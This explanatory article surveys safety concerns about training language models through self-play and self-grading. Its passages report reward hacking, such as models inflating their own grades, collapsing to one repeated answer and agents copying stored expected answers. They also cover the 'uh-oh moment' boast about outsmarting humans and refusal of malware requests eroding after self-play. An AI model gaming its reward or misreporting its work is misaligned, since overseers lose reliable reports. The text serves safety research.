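# Alignment concerns about self-play and self-rewarding training without human data

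## How a model can train on tasks and scores it produces itself

Self-play and self-rewarding training are methods for improving a language model without new examples or grades from people. A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers usually turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on answers that people wrote or ranked, so that it follows requests and usually refuses harmful ones. Many also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. People ordinarily choose the tasks and supply the correct answers. In a human-free training loop, they supply neither the tasks nor the scores, though they still build the starting model and the checker and write the prompts.

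Researchers want models to produce their own training tasks and scores because expert-written problems are slow and expensive to produce, and a system more capable than the experts might learn little from them. The safety objections also stem from removing people from the process. When people choose tasks or read answers, they have a chance to notice that training is going wrong.

### What the rules of chess supply

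Self-play is training in which a model learns from tasks or opponents that it, or a copy of it, provides. The technique is decades older than today's language models. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in synthetic software environments, lists TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, among the early examples. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play, with no knowledge of chess except the rules. It played both sides of every game, and the rules determined the result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to predict results more accurately and to give higher probability to the moves its search had favoured. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours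 of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it.

The rules of a game provide both tasks and scores, because every position that legal play can reach is a problem to solve and the rules determine who won. Language models have no equivalent rules to determine which questions are worth asking or whether an essay or piece of medical advice is good, so self-play for them needs another source of tasks and another source of scores. The source of scores is harder to replace. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argued that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself.

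### The Absolute Zero loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rulebook with the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. A single language model writes tasks as the proposer and answers them as the solver. The paper also coined the phrase "uh-oh moment" for a worrying passage that one of its trained models wrote.

Each round begins with a prompt that shows the proposer six programs from earlier rounds and asks for a new one that differs from them, together with an input to run it on. (Before the first round, the base model generates the stored examples itself. Zhao and colleagues gave it one starting program, a function that returns its input unchanged, and noted that the loop could start without it.) Python then runs the proposed program. The proposal is kept if the program finishes without an error, returns something, uses no software module from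 a forbidden list, and gives the same output on a second run. That output becomes the correct answer. The model then receives the task with one piece missing and tries to fill it in, and Python checks the attempt. The resulting score is a verifiable reward, meaning that a program computes it, for instance by running code and comparing outputs, without relying on opinion.

Which piece is missing depends on the type of task.

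- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output; any input that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short message from the proposer about the program, and has to write a program that also handles the hidden half.

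The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate over several attempts at each task. If that rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the reward is 1 minus the rate. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward is 0, because the solver has nothing to learn from such a task. Zhao and colleagues used eight attempts, so two successes give a rate of 0.25 and a reward of 0.75.

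The stated aim is moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely gets right. A task solved once in eight attempts receives 0.875, while one solved four times receives only 0.5. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate. A task that the solver would get right one time in twenty has about a two-thirds chance of showing no success in eight attempts, in which case it receives no reward. Later systems changed the reward. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, used one that peaks when the solver succeeds exactly half the time, so four successes in eight would receive 1 and two would receive 0.5. *CompassPlay* (2026) stopped targeting difficulty and instead rewarded tasks that change the solver in the same direction as a reference set would. It beat Absolute Zero on both coding and mathematics,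 though the reference set for coding came from outside the loop.

The solver's reward is simpler: 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but well-formed one, and −1 for a malformed one. A proposal that fails Python's checks also counts as malformed. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the same role and task type, then updates the one model that plays both roles. Zhao and colleagues ran this training for 500 steps.

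Much of the later safety argument depends on what these scores leave out. A model of this kind writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer, but only the format of that text affects its score. The proposer's reward likewise measures only a task's validity and difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also left out the penalty that many training recipes include to keep a model close to its starting point. As a result, no term in the objective protects whatever safe habits the model had at the start, though this does not in itself make the trained model unsafe.

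On the coding and mathematics benchmarks its designers chose, the method raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model, already specialised for code, from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Zhao and colleagues also tested a general-purpose model of the same size, which averaged 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when they trained only the solver. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising on many problems with checked answers, and a smaller part from learning to set better problems. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extended the method from short programs to long tasks in interactive environments, again with no human-written tasks, demonstrations or reward labels.

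### Scores that come from the model itself

Running a program in Python can show what it returns, but Python can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like writing that letter, some researchers turned to self-rewarding training, in which the model scores its own answers and learns from those scores.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method that gave the approach its name. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 examples of good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and graded each answer out of 5, following a human-written prompt that awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to write the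 higher-scoring one. The improved model produced and graded the next batch. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test, judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. In a related method, self-distillation, the developer trains a model to produce without a hint what it would have produced with the hint.

Majority voting is the other common substitute for an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same question 64 times and treated its most frequent answer as correct. Answers that matched it scored 1 and the rest scored 0. This training raised one mathematics model's score on a 2024 competition test from 12.9% to 40.2%, without the model ever being given a correct answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also removed the human-written questions. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, invents problems, and a second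 copy, the Solver, learns to answer them, with the Solver's majority vote as the answer key.

In both self-grading and majority voting, nothing outside the model checks the score. A self-grading model gives high scores to any style of answer it overrates, and majority voting treats a mistake as correct if the model repeats it in most of its attempts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" because it lacks an outside check, and calls Absolute Zero "grounded".

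Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that more votes do not fix this. Extra votes quickly reduce errors caused by bad luck in sampling, but when the model's most probable answer is wrong, they make the majority more likely to be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time, a single attempt is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three about 65%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The vote looks more decisive even though it is less reliable, and Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside supervision there is in general no way to detect the error. The problem can grow during training because the questions get harder. The trade outlet VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of R-Zero's self-made answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the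 third.

A hybrid design trains a separate judge. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *J-Zero* that a judge trained on its own rankings may reinforce its own biases. They instead train their judge on pairs of answers, which they rank by how each answer was produced. For example, they rank an answer from the model that practises answering above one from the model that only sets the questions. It is reasonable to assume that the first is better on average, but this is weaker evidence than running the code.

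### What people still decide

The phrase "zero data" describes only the training examples, and the methods differ in how much human material they still use.

| Method | Source of the tasks | Source of the score | Human or outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Silver and colleagues) | Games against itself | Rules of the game | The rules |
| Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) | The model as proposer | Python | One trivial program, prompts, checks |
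| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | A fixed language model shown human examples | The model's own grade | 4,830 training examples, grading prompt |
| TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | Existing test questions | Majority of the model's answers | The questions |
| R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | The Challenger | Majority of the Solver's answers | No existing tasks or labels |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | A Challenger | A judge model | An existing model for scoring answers |

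Every language model in the table also starts from pretraining on a large body of text, most of it written by people. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random weights, Absolute Zero started from a model that could already write Python. Any attitudes and habits the model had picked up from its pretraining text were present before the first round of self-play.

In Absolute Zero, people also chose the checker, which determined what kinds of task were possible. In the prompts they wrote, they asked the proposer for programs that demand "deep algorithmic reasoning" from a "test subject" and listed difficulty and creativity among the criteria. They banned 15 Python modules and functions, including some that could interfere with the computer running the code and others, such as those for random numbers and the time of day, that would make a program's output unpredictable. The bans protect the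 interpreter and the answer key but don't limit what the model may learn or write in its reasoning. People also decided when to stop. Yuan and colleagues handed part of that decision to another company's model, Claude 2, which compared successive versions of theirs. People keep control of such a loop through these choices, most of which they make before training starts.

Critics of training without human data raise three concerns. The first is safety drift, in which a model gradually loses safe behaviour during training that was not meant to change it. One possible sign is a fall in the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. The second is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. In a form of reward hacking called wireheading, the model manipulates the measurement itself, for example by giving itself top marks.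 The third is runaway improvement, in which AI systems might help build better successors that then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. Under the intelligence explosion hypothesis, this process continues until capability grows far faster than people can follow.

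## What was observed in models trained by the Absolute Zero method

### The "uh-oh moment"

The "uh-oh moment" occurred in one of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained with Absolute Zero, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. At step 132, while planning a new task as the proposer, the model called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output would be very hard to work out. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

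Zhao and colleagues reported "several instances" of worrying reasoning from the Llama version and printed one. They described it as unexpected and potentially unsafe, and encouraged others to investigate. They acknowledged that they had not addressed how to safely manage a system of self-improving parts, and concluded that Absolute Zero still needs oversight even though it needs fewer people to write tasks.

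In context, the passage is a plan for a puzzle. The proposer is prompted to write a hard program for a "test subject", in what the prompt calls an I.Q. test, and to begin by planning how the program will be challenging. It is also rewarded for difficulty. A model that follows these instructions will naturally write about defeating whoever attempts the puzzle. Another proposer in the same paper planned an "intelligent problem" with long multi-step reasoning, which is much the same goal without the bravado. The word "convoluted" also fits what training encouraged. When the solver rebuilt programs that the proposer had written, its versions were slightly simpler on average, and Zhao and colleagues took this to mean that the proposer often made its code look more convoluted than necessary.

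The model added the part about machines competing with people and humans being less intelligent, which isn't in the prompt. It may have come from pretraining text, which contains many stories and boasts about clever machines.

The Llama version was also a weak model, and its reasoning was often muddled. It averaged 3.4 out of 100 on the mathematics benchmarks before training and 6.8 afterwards. In another printed example, it had to predict what a short program returns for the word "cookie". It claimed that a variable contained "codecandide", a string that appears nowhere in the program, and that a comparison succeeded when it fails, but it still gave the right answer. Zhao and colleagues offered this as an example of the model keeping track of a program's state, but it also shows that the model can give a right answer after wrong reasoning. Since the solver's reward depends on the answer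 and the format, such reasoning can receive full reward. It would be unwise to treat one sentence from such a model as a reliable statement of its goals.

Even if this less alarming reading is correct, the passage is a good reason to monitor such training, though it is weak evidence that self-play had given the model a hostile aim. Nobody designing the system expected the passage, and no part of the reward discouraged it. The accompanying program would have passed the Python check if it ran properly, whatever the plan said about humans, so someone had to read the text to notice the problem.

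To distinguish a stray boast from something more serious, it would help to know how often such text appears, whether it appears before training, and whether the model's behaviour changes along with it. Zhao and colleagues gave no count. Their settings imply 192 proposals per step, or about 25,000 by step 132, so "several instances" could be a very small share, depending on how many proposals anyone read. They also didn't report a comparison with the untrained model, although the material for one must have existed. Before any training, the same Llama model answered the same kind of prompt to fill the initial store of examples, which held at least 256 valid programs. If boasts about outsmarting humans were equally common in those answers, self-play could not be their source.

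### Harmful requests before and after self-play

There is better evidence on behaviour, although it comes from different models. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what they call misevolution, in which a self-improving system develops in unintended and harmful ways. They tested four of the models that Zhao and colleagues had released, all trained from Qwen2.5 models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared each with the model it was trained from. They did not test the Llama version.

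The tests gave the models harmful requests directly, without trying to get around their safeguards. HarmBench has 400 such requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000. For these three, Shao and colleagues reported a safe rate, the share of answers that a judging model did not class as harmful. For RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious software, they reported the refusal rate for the two models specialised in code.

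| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

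Every figure fell, though some of the drops are small enough to be chance when taken alone. For example, the 4.5-point fall on HarmBench for the smallest general model amounts to 18 requests out of 400. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the SALAD-Bench results, because a six-point fall across 21,000 requests is far larger than sampling error. The most striking result is on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coding model refused about 50 of the 160 requests for malicious software before self-play and one afterwards. A plausible explanation is that the training rewards the solver for completing every coding task and never for declining one.

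A falling safe rate is harder to interpret than a falling refusal rate, since an answer can count as safe when the model declines or when it rambles and produces nothing usable. A model that becomes more competent may therefore score as less safe without becoming more willing to help with harm. A further complication with HEx-PHI is that Shao and colleagues counted an answer as safe unless it received the worst of five grades, which a judge reserves for full compliance.

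All four starting models were base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. They still declined some requests, presumably because of patterns in their pretraining text. Self-play weakened that tendency, so "lost alignment" here does not mean the loss of a trained safeguard. These results cannot show how well such a safeguard would survive self-play.

Shao and colleagues found similar declines in two systems that had such training, though neither used Absolute Zero. One was a planning agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained on generated tasks. The other, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that a companion program makes gradually harder. After training, SEAgent's rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% over 140 tests. It also carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, such as splicing a horrific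 picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7B Qwen models for 200 steps, repeating HarmBench every ten steps to see when the safety loss occurs. The smoothed curves slope downwards throughout, with no sudden drop. This gradual safety drift suggests that a developer who tested regularly could notice the loss as it builds up and stop training.

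Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by training the 7B general model, after self-play, to prefer the safer answer in each of 1,000 pairs. Its HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% originally. They called the repair partial and noted that it brings human data and supervision back into a process meant to do without them. But the remaining gap is five requests out of 400, which is too small to establish that the repair fell short. A better test would apply the same training to the coding models, which had almost stopped refusing malware requests.

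### Models that had already learned to refuse

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with instruction-tuned models, which makes their results more relevant to the systems people use. They trained small models from three families (Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B) for 500 steps each, once with Absolute Zero and once with EVOL-RL, which trains models on mathematics problems and treats the majority answer as correct. They measured how often the models refused the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

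Before training, the models refused 96–99% of the harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at roughly 70–75%. Under EVOL-RL, the three model families declined by similar amounts: Qwen3 fell from 99.04% to 69.85%, Gemma from 98.65% to 75.38% and Llama from 96.22% to 72.13%. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for Absolute Zero. In a longer run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model's safety score dropped to 61.24%, so the decline had slowed but not stopped at 500 steps.

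The proposed remedy holds the internal features that drive refusal steady while the rest of the model learns. The three-stage procedure relies on transcoders, which are separately trained networks that translate the activity inside a language model into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

1. Before self-play, Liu and colleagues ran 1,429 harmful prompts through the model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of a refusal. The estimate multiplies the feature's activity by the rate at which a small change in it would alter the log-probability of refusing.
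2. They kept the features that contributed strongly across three different prompt collections. This "safety circuit" contained between 1.2% and 1.8% of all the features.
3. During self-play, they compared the activity of these features with their activity in the original model, using 64 reference prompts, and subtracted a penalty from the training objective in proportion to the difference. Changes to other features carried no penalty.

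Liu and colleagues tested the circuit by setting its features to zero in the Llama model, which cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. Rescaling a random set of features of equal size made no consistent difference. The circuit clearly matters, but about half the refusals remained without it, so other parts of the model must contribute too. This weakens the paper's mathematical guarantee, which assumes that refusal depends mainly on the circuit. Under that assumption, they prove that if the measured difference in the circuit stays below some value ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most a constant times √ε.

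Anchoring kept refusals above 95% in all three families under both training methods, and the gains in capability matched those of unrestricted training. On a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, the safety score after 500 steps was 98.47% with anchoring and 69.85% without it, while the capability scores were almost identical at 64.58 and 64.72. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a separate model that penalised unsafe answers during training, but this only partly protected refusals and reduced what the model learned.

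Anchoring makes the model refuse some harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with 1,000 ordinary instructions, varying the strength of the penalty. The model refused fewer harmful requests when the penalty was too weak, and far more harmless ones when it was too strong. At their preferred setting of 0.8, it wrongly refused less than 18% of harmless requests. A rate near 18% would mean refusing more than one harmless request in six, which few users would tolerate. The paper elsewhere gives the setting as 0.1, although in the same test even 0.5 brought refusals of harmful requests to only around 90%. Anyone applying the method would first need to resolve that discrepancy.

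The remedy is also narrow by design. It preserves a behavior the model already has, and people must supply the harmful prompts used to identify that behavior. It would not address a strange plan in the proposer's reasoning, because that reasoning is not a response to a harmful request.

### Whether self-play causes the loss

Almost any further training might reduce a model's refusals, so a fall in refusals after self-play does not show that self-play caused it. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2023 by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. One common explanation is that safety training changes a model's behaviour only shallowly, so later training for another purpose easily overwrites those changes.

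A commenter in a forum discussion of Zhao and colleagues' paper proposed a mechanism specific to self-play. If the solver sometimes refused tasks that seemed unethical, those tasks would count as difficult, and the proposer could learn to earn a higher reward by setting them. The solver would then learn to stop refusing, and the change might spread to other behaviour. The rewards permit this because a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer. But when Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from an Absolute Zero run on the 7B coding model, they found ordinary programming exercises with no explicitly harmful content. The mechanism remains possible, particularly for models that refuse more readily, but it does not seem to explain the losses seen so far.

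Shao and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the missing control. They took the problems that the coding model had solved correctly during self-play and used them for ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples. The HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25% after this training, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They concluded that the pressure to optimise, more than the content of the data, might be a primary cause. The result is also evidence against blaming the self-play loop, since imitation lowered the safe rate more than self-play did with the same material. The experiment does not test whether the source of the tasks matters, because the model wrote them in both cases.

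In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined models trained with verifiable rewards on compiled sets of human-written mathematics and coding problems. They report that this training maintained or improved safety across five sets of harmful prompts while improving reasoning. One of the models started from Qwen2.5-7B, the base model that became less safe under Absolute Zero in tests by Shao and colleagues.

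Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety might survive. They treat each answer as following one of several paths, where path r has a chance g(r) of solving the task and a chance s(r) of being safe. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each path by a weight

w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

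and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The resulting change in safety is at most the covariance between s and w, divided by the average of w. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Suppose a model follows two paths equally often, one safe 90% of the time and the other 50%, so that it is safe 70% of the time overall. If both paths solve tasks equally well, training doesn't change how often the model follows each. If the less safe path solves more tasks and training gives it three times the weight of the other, the model follows it 75% of the time and is safe only 60% of the time overall.

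This reasoning is not very reassuring for Absolute Zero, which has no penalty for moving away from the original model. As β approaches zero, the weights can grow without limit, and so can the preference for whichever path scores best. The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Practice on coding puzzles can therefore change how a model responds to a request for malware, even though its training includes no such requests.

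The two studies of Qwen2.5-7B used different harmful prompts and different judges, and Cho and colleagues stopped their training runs early, so comparing the results cannot establish that human-written tasks are safe and self-written ones are not. Another commenter in the discussion of Zhao and colleagues' paper argued that learning from any reward signal, rather than from human examples, makes models less well behaved, and that a model's control over its own training is not the problem. The findings on human-written tasks are evidence against such a general claim, and the supervised experiment shows that imitation can also do harm, at least when the model imitates its own examples.

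Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared self-play with equivalent training on human-written tasks, and Cho and colleagues included no self-play models. A proper comparison would train two copies of one instruction-tuned model with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, one on human-written tasks and the other on tasks generated through self-play. Training a second pair with a penalty for moving away from the original model would show how much of the loss of safety comes from omitting that penalty. A rougher comparison could use existing models. Zhao and colleagues released theirs, and the model trained from Qwen2.5-7B that Cho and colleagues tested is also public, so anyone could test both on the same harmful requests.

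## Experiments in which models grade or teach themselves

### When the grade is the reward

Absolute Zero used Python to score its models, so its results cannot show what happens when a model sets its own score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this directly by training models under three conditions.

- In the control condition, the model answered a task, and an external measure of the answer set the reward.
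- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. The reward still came from the external measure.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model answered and graded in the same way, and its grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The honest and selfgrade conditions used identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's own grade counted towards its reward.

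The effect was largest on summarisation. When the Llama model's own grades were its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, accuracy was about 0.20. Accuracy here is how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, not the fraction of summaries that were correct. A score of 0.05 means the summaries shared very little wording with the references.

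The models also overrated their summaries in the honest condition, where their grades did not affect their reward. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 in the selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting call the smaller gap baseline overconfidence, though some of it may come from the accuracy measure, since a good summary can use different words from the reference. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the honest condition was close to zero or negative.

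Models that inflated their own grades didn't always do the task badly. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But in this condition only the grade earned reward, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

They also proved a lemma about when cheating earns a model more reward than honest work. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and that the model can always award itself a 1. Cheating then earns at least 1 − r more on average than honest work. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.8 on average, cheating earns at least 0.2 more.

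The result holds however much future rewards count. Suppose each round's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. A model that always awards itself the top mark collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it works honestly in the first round and cheats from then on, it collects at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, which is again 0.2 less.

The lemma holds only if the top mark is available in every round and always brings the full reward. If someone checked a random 30% of grades and gave inflated ones a reward of 0, cheating would average 0.7 and honest work, at 0.8, would score higher. Training may not find the best strategy that the lemma describes, but in the summarisation experiment it did so within 500 rounds.

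Yuan and colleagues' version of self-rewarding training left less room for this kind of cheating because it used grades only to rank answers to the same request. Adding a point to every grade would not have changed the ranking. The danger in their method is that the model may grade a worse answer above a better one.

Africa and Ting found evidence in favour of keeping a model's grades separate from its reward, but they warn that this may not be enough for more capable systems. A model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether a developer deploys it. The experiment didn't test this.

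### When agreement replaces correctness

Under majority voting, a model can raise its score by making its answers agree, though it can't set the score directly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when this training continues for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with a vote over 32 answers to each problem.

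On two of the three problem collections used for training, the method's best accuracy on separate competition problems matched that of training with true answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy initially rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with true answers kept improving.

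The model's reward jumped as its accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues found that its output had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that gives one answer to everything receives full reward because its answers always match. The collapse happened even though their training included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which Absolute Zero omits. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar sharp decline under majority voting in three other Qwen models.

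R-Zero deteriorated more gradually, with its label accuracy falling from 79% to 63%. Huang and colleagues measured this by taking 200 questions from each round and checking the majority answers against those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they treated as always right. Much of the decline came from harder questions. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority voting in a different self-training system was 35% accurate by the fifth round.

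R-Zero improved its models for a while despite wrong labels. The average mathematics score of its four-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues concluded that greater size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), whose team includes R-Zero's lead author, explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how a model can learn from so many wrong labels. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies the total to the model's parameters. Changes from wrong labels mostly cancel out when they point in unrelated directions, while the useful changes share a direction and accumulate. In large batches, using four times as many questions roughly doubles the total change from unrelated errors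 but quadruples the total from the shared signal.

They tested this by comparing the direction of an update based on imperfect scores with the direction of one based on true answers. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. For a small Qwen3 model, they obtained these results:

| How the scores went wrong | Share of scores that were wrong | Agreement with the true direction |
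|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors chosen by the length of the response | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Errors chosen by the length of the response | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.) Random errors left the direction of training intact, but the same share of errors nearly destroyed it when they followed a common rule. This may also help explain the collapse on DAPO, because a model that gives the same answer to every question makes errors that follow a common pattern and therefore no longer cancel out.

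Wang and colleagues argue that extra votes can make a wrong majority more certain. This is correct for a single question, but training on many other questions can still correct the mistake. In the first batch that Wilson and colleagues used to train a larger Qwen3 model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

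Their evidence covers only short training runs. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer was right on 77.2% of a standard set of 500 problems, up from 74.7%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors were also accumulating slightly faster than random ones would. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse only after several hundred steps, so the two sets of results are compatible.

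Most of this research used Qwen models, which may be unusually well suited to the method. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models could learn from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where their pretraining was strong. Llama models quickly earned high rewards but learned little that helped on new problems. More pretraining on mathematics and training on examples of worked reasoning overcame this in one Llama model, which suggests that success depends heavily on what a model learned before self-rewarding training began.

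Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to stop training when performance peaks, as measured on a small set of problems with known answers; holding out 1% of DAPO was enough. Another is to train on the original model's majority answers and keep them fixed. The last is to train on only the easiest third of the problems. Early stopping brings back some human data because it needs known answers. Fixed labels made training stable with little downside in their experiment, but Wilson and colleagues found that such labels provided much less of the useful update than fresh votes. Choosing easy problems conflicts with the design of R-Zero, which rewards its Challenger most for questions that split the Solver's votes evenly.

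### Stronger judges and program-checked scores

One reply to concerns about self-grading is that better judges are harder to fool. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. An unchanging copy of the same model judged whether each answer was correct, and a program separately checked those judgements. With three of the four judging prompts, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training improved the model by about 20%, as much as training on the program's scores did.

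GPT-4o was a much more reliable judge than the small Qwen model with every prompt Simonds and colleagues used. GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems from a university integration contest, but a Qwen model improved from 50% to 67% on them with GPT-4o as its judge. A judge can therefore be useful without being better at the task, because checking an integral is easier than finding one. This advantage is likely to be smaller for summaries or advice, which have no equivalent check.

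The improvement also relied on a judge from outside the loop. A model that grades itself can't use a stronger judge, and its ability to exploit the judge may grow along with its ability to judge. Simonds and colleagues leave open which ability would grow faster.

The problem persists with newer models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that repeatedly rewrite the instructions of AI agents, mostly ones that review contracts, to raise their test scores. The agents and judges all came from one family of leading models released in 2026. In one system, the rewriting added vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding faults in contracts.

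Training the judge alongside the model may help the judge keep up as the model improves. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues updated the judge every round. The model continued to improve through at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another self-play method declined after two. This is encouraging, but the judge began as an existing model built for scoring answers, so some of its standards came from outside the loop.

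Another reply is to replace the judge with a program. Zhao and colleagues argued that the Python checks in Absolute Zero help prevent the exploitation that learned judges allow, and Chu and colleagues call both program checks and majority votes "relatively difficult to exploit". The collapse under majority voting is evidence against that claim for votes. The claim is stronger for programs because persuasive wording has no effect on a Python interpreter, but it still depends on the model being unable to access the answer key.

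Wahi reports that in some early runs, agents had access to stored results from previous tests, including the expected answers, and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without that access, the score was 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, every run with access scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. One faulty case exposed the copying, because the agents gave its expected answer even though no honest reading of the contract would produce it. Wahi now deliberately includes cases like this, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

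This is only indirect evidence about Absolute Zero, because a language model scored the contract answers and no training changed the agents' parameters. But a program that compared each answer with the key would also have accepted the copied ones. A verifiable reward therefore needs a secure environment as well as a correct checking rule. This matters for Absolute Zero because Python runs code that the model wrote.

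Programs can also reward failure without any access to the answers. In another of Wahi's systems, a model graded software from 1 to 5 while an automated process rewrote the model's instructions. One rewrite deleted the grading criteria, and the scoring program could no longer read the model's output, so it recorded every grade as a 3. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human grades than the model's original grades were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version.

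### Learning from a harmless hint

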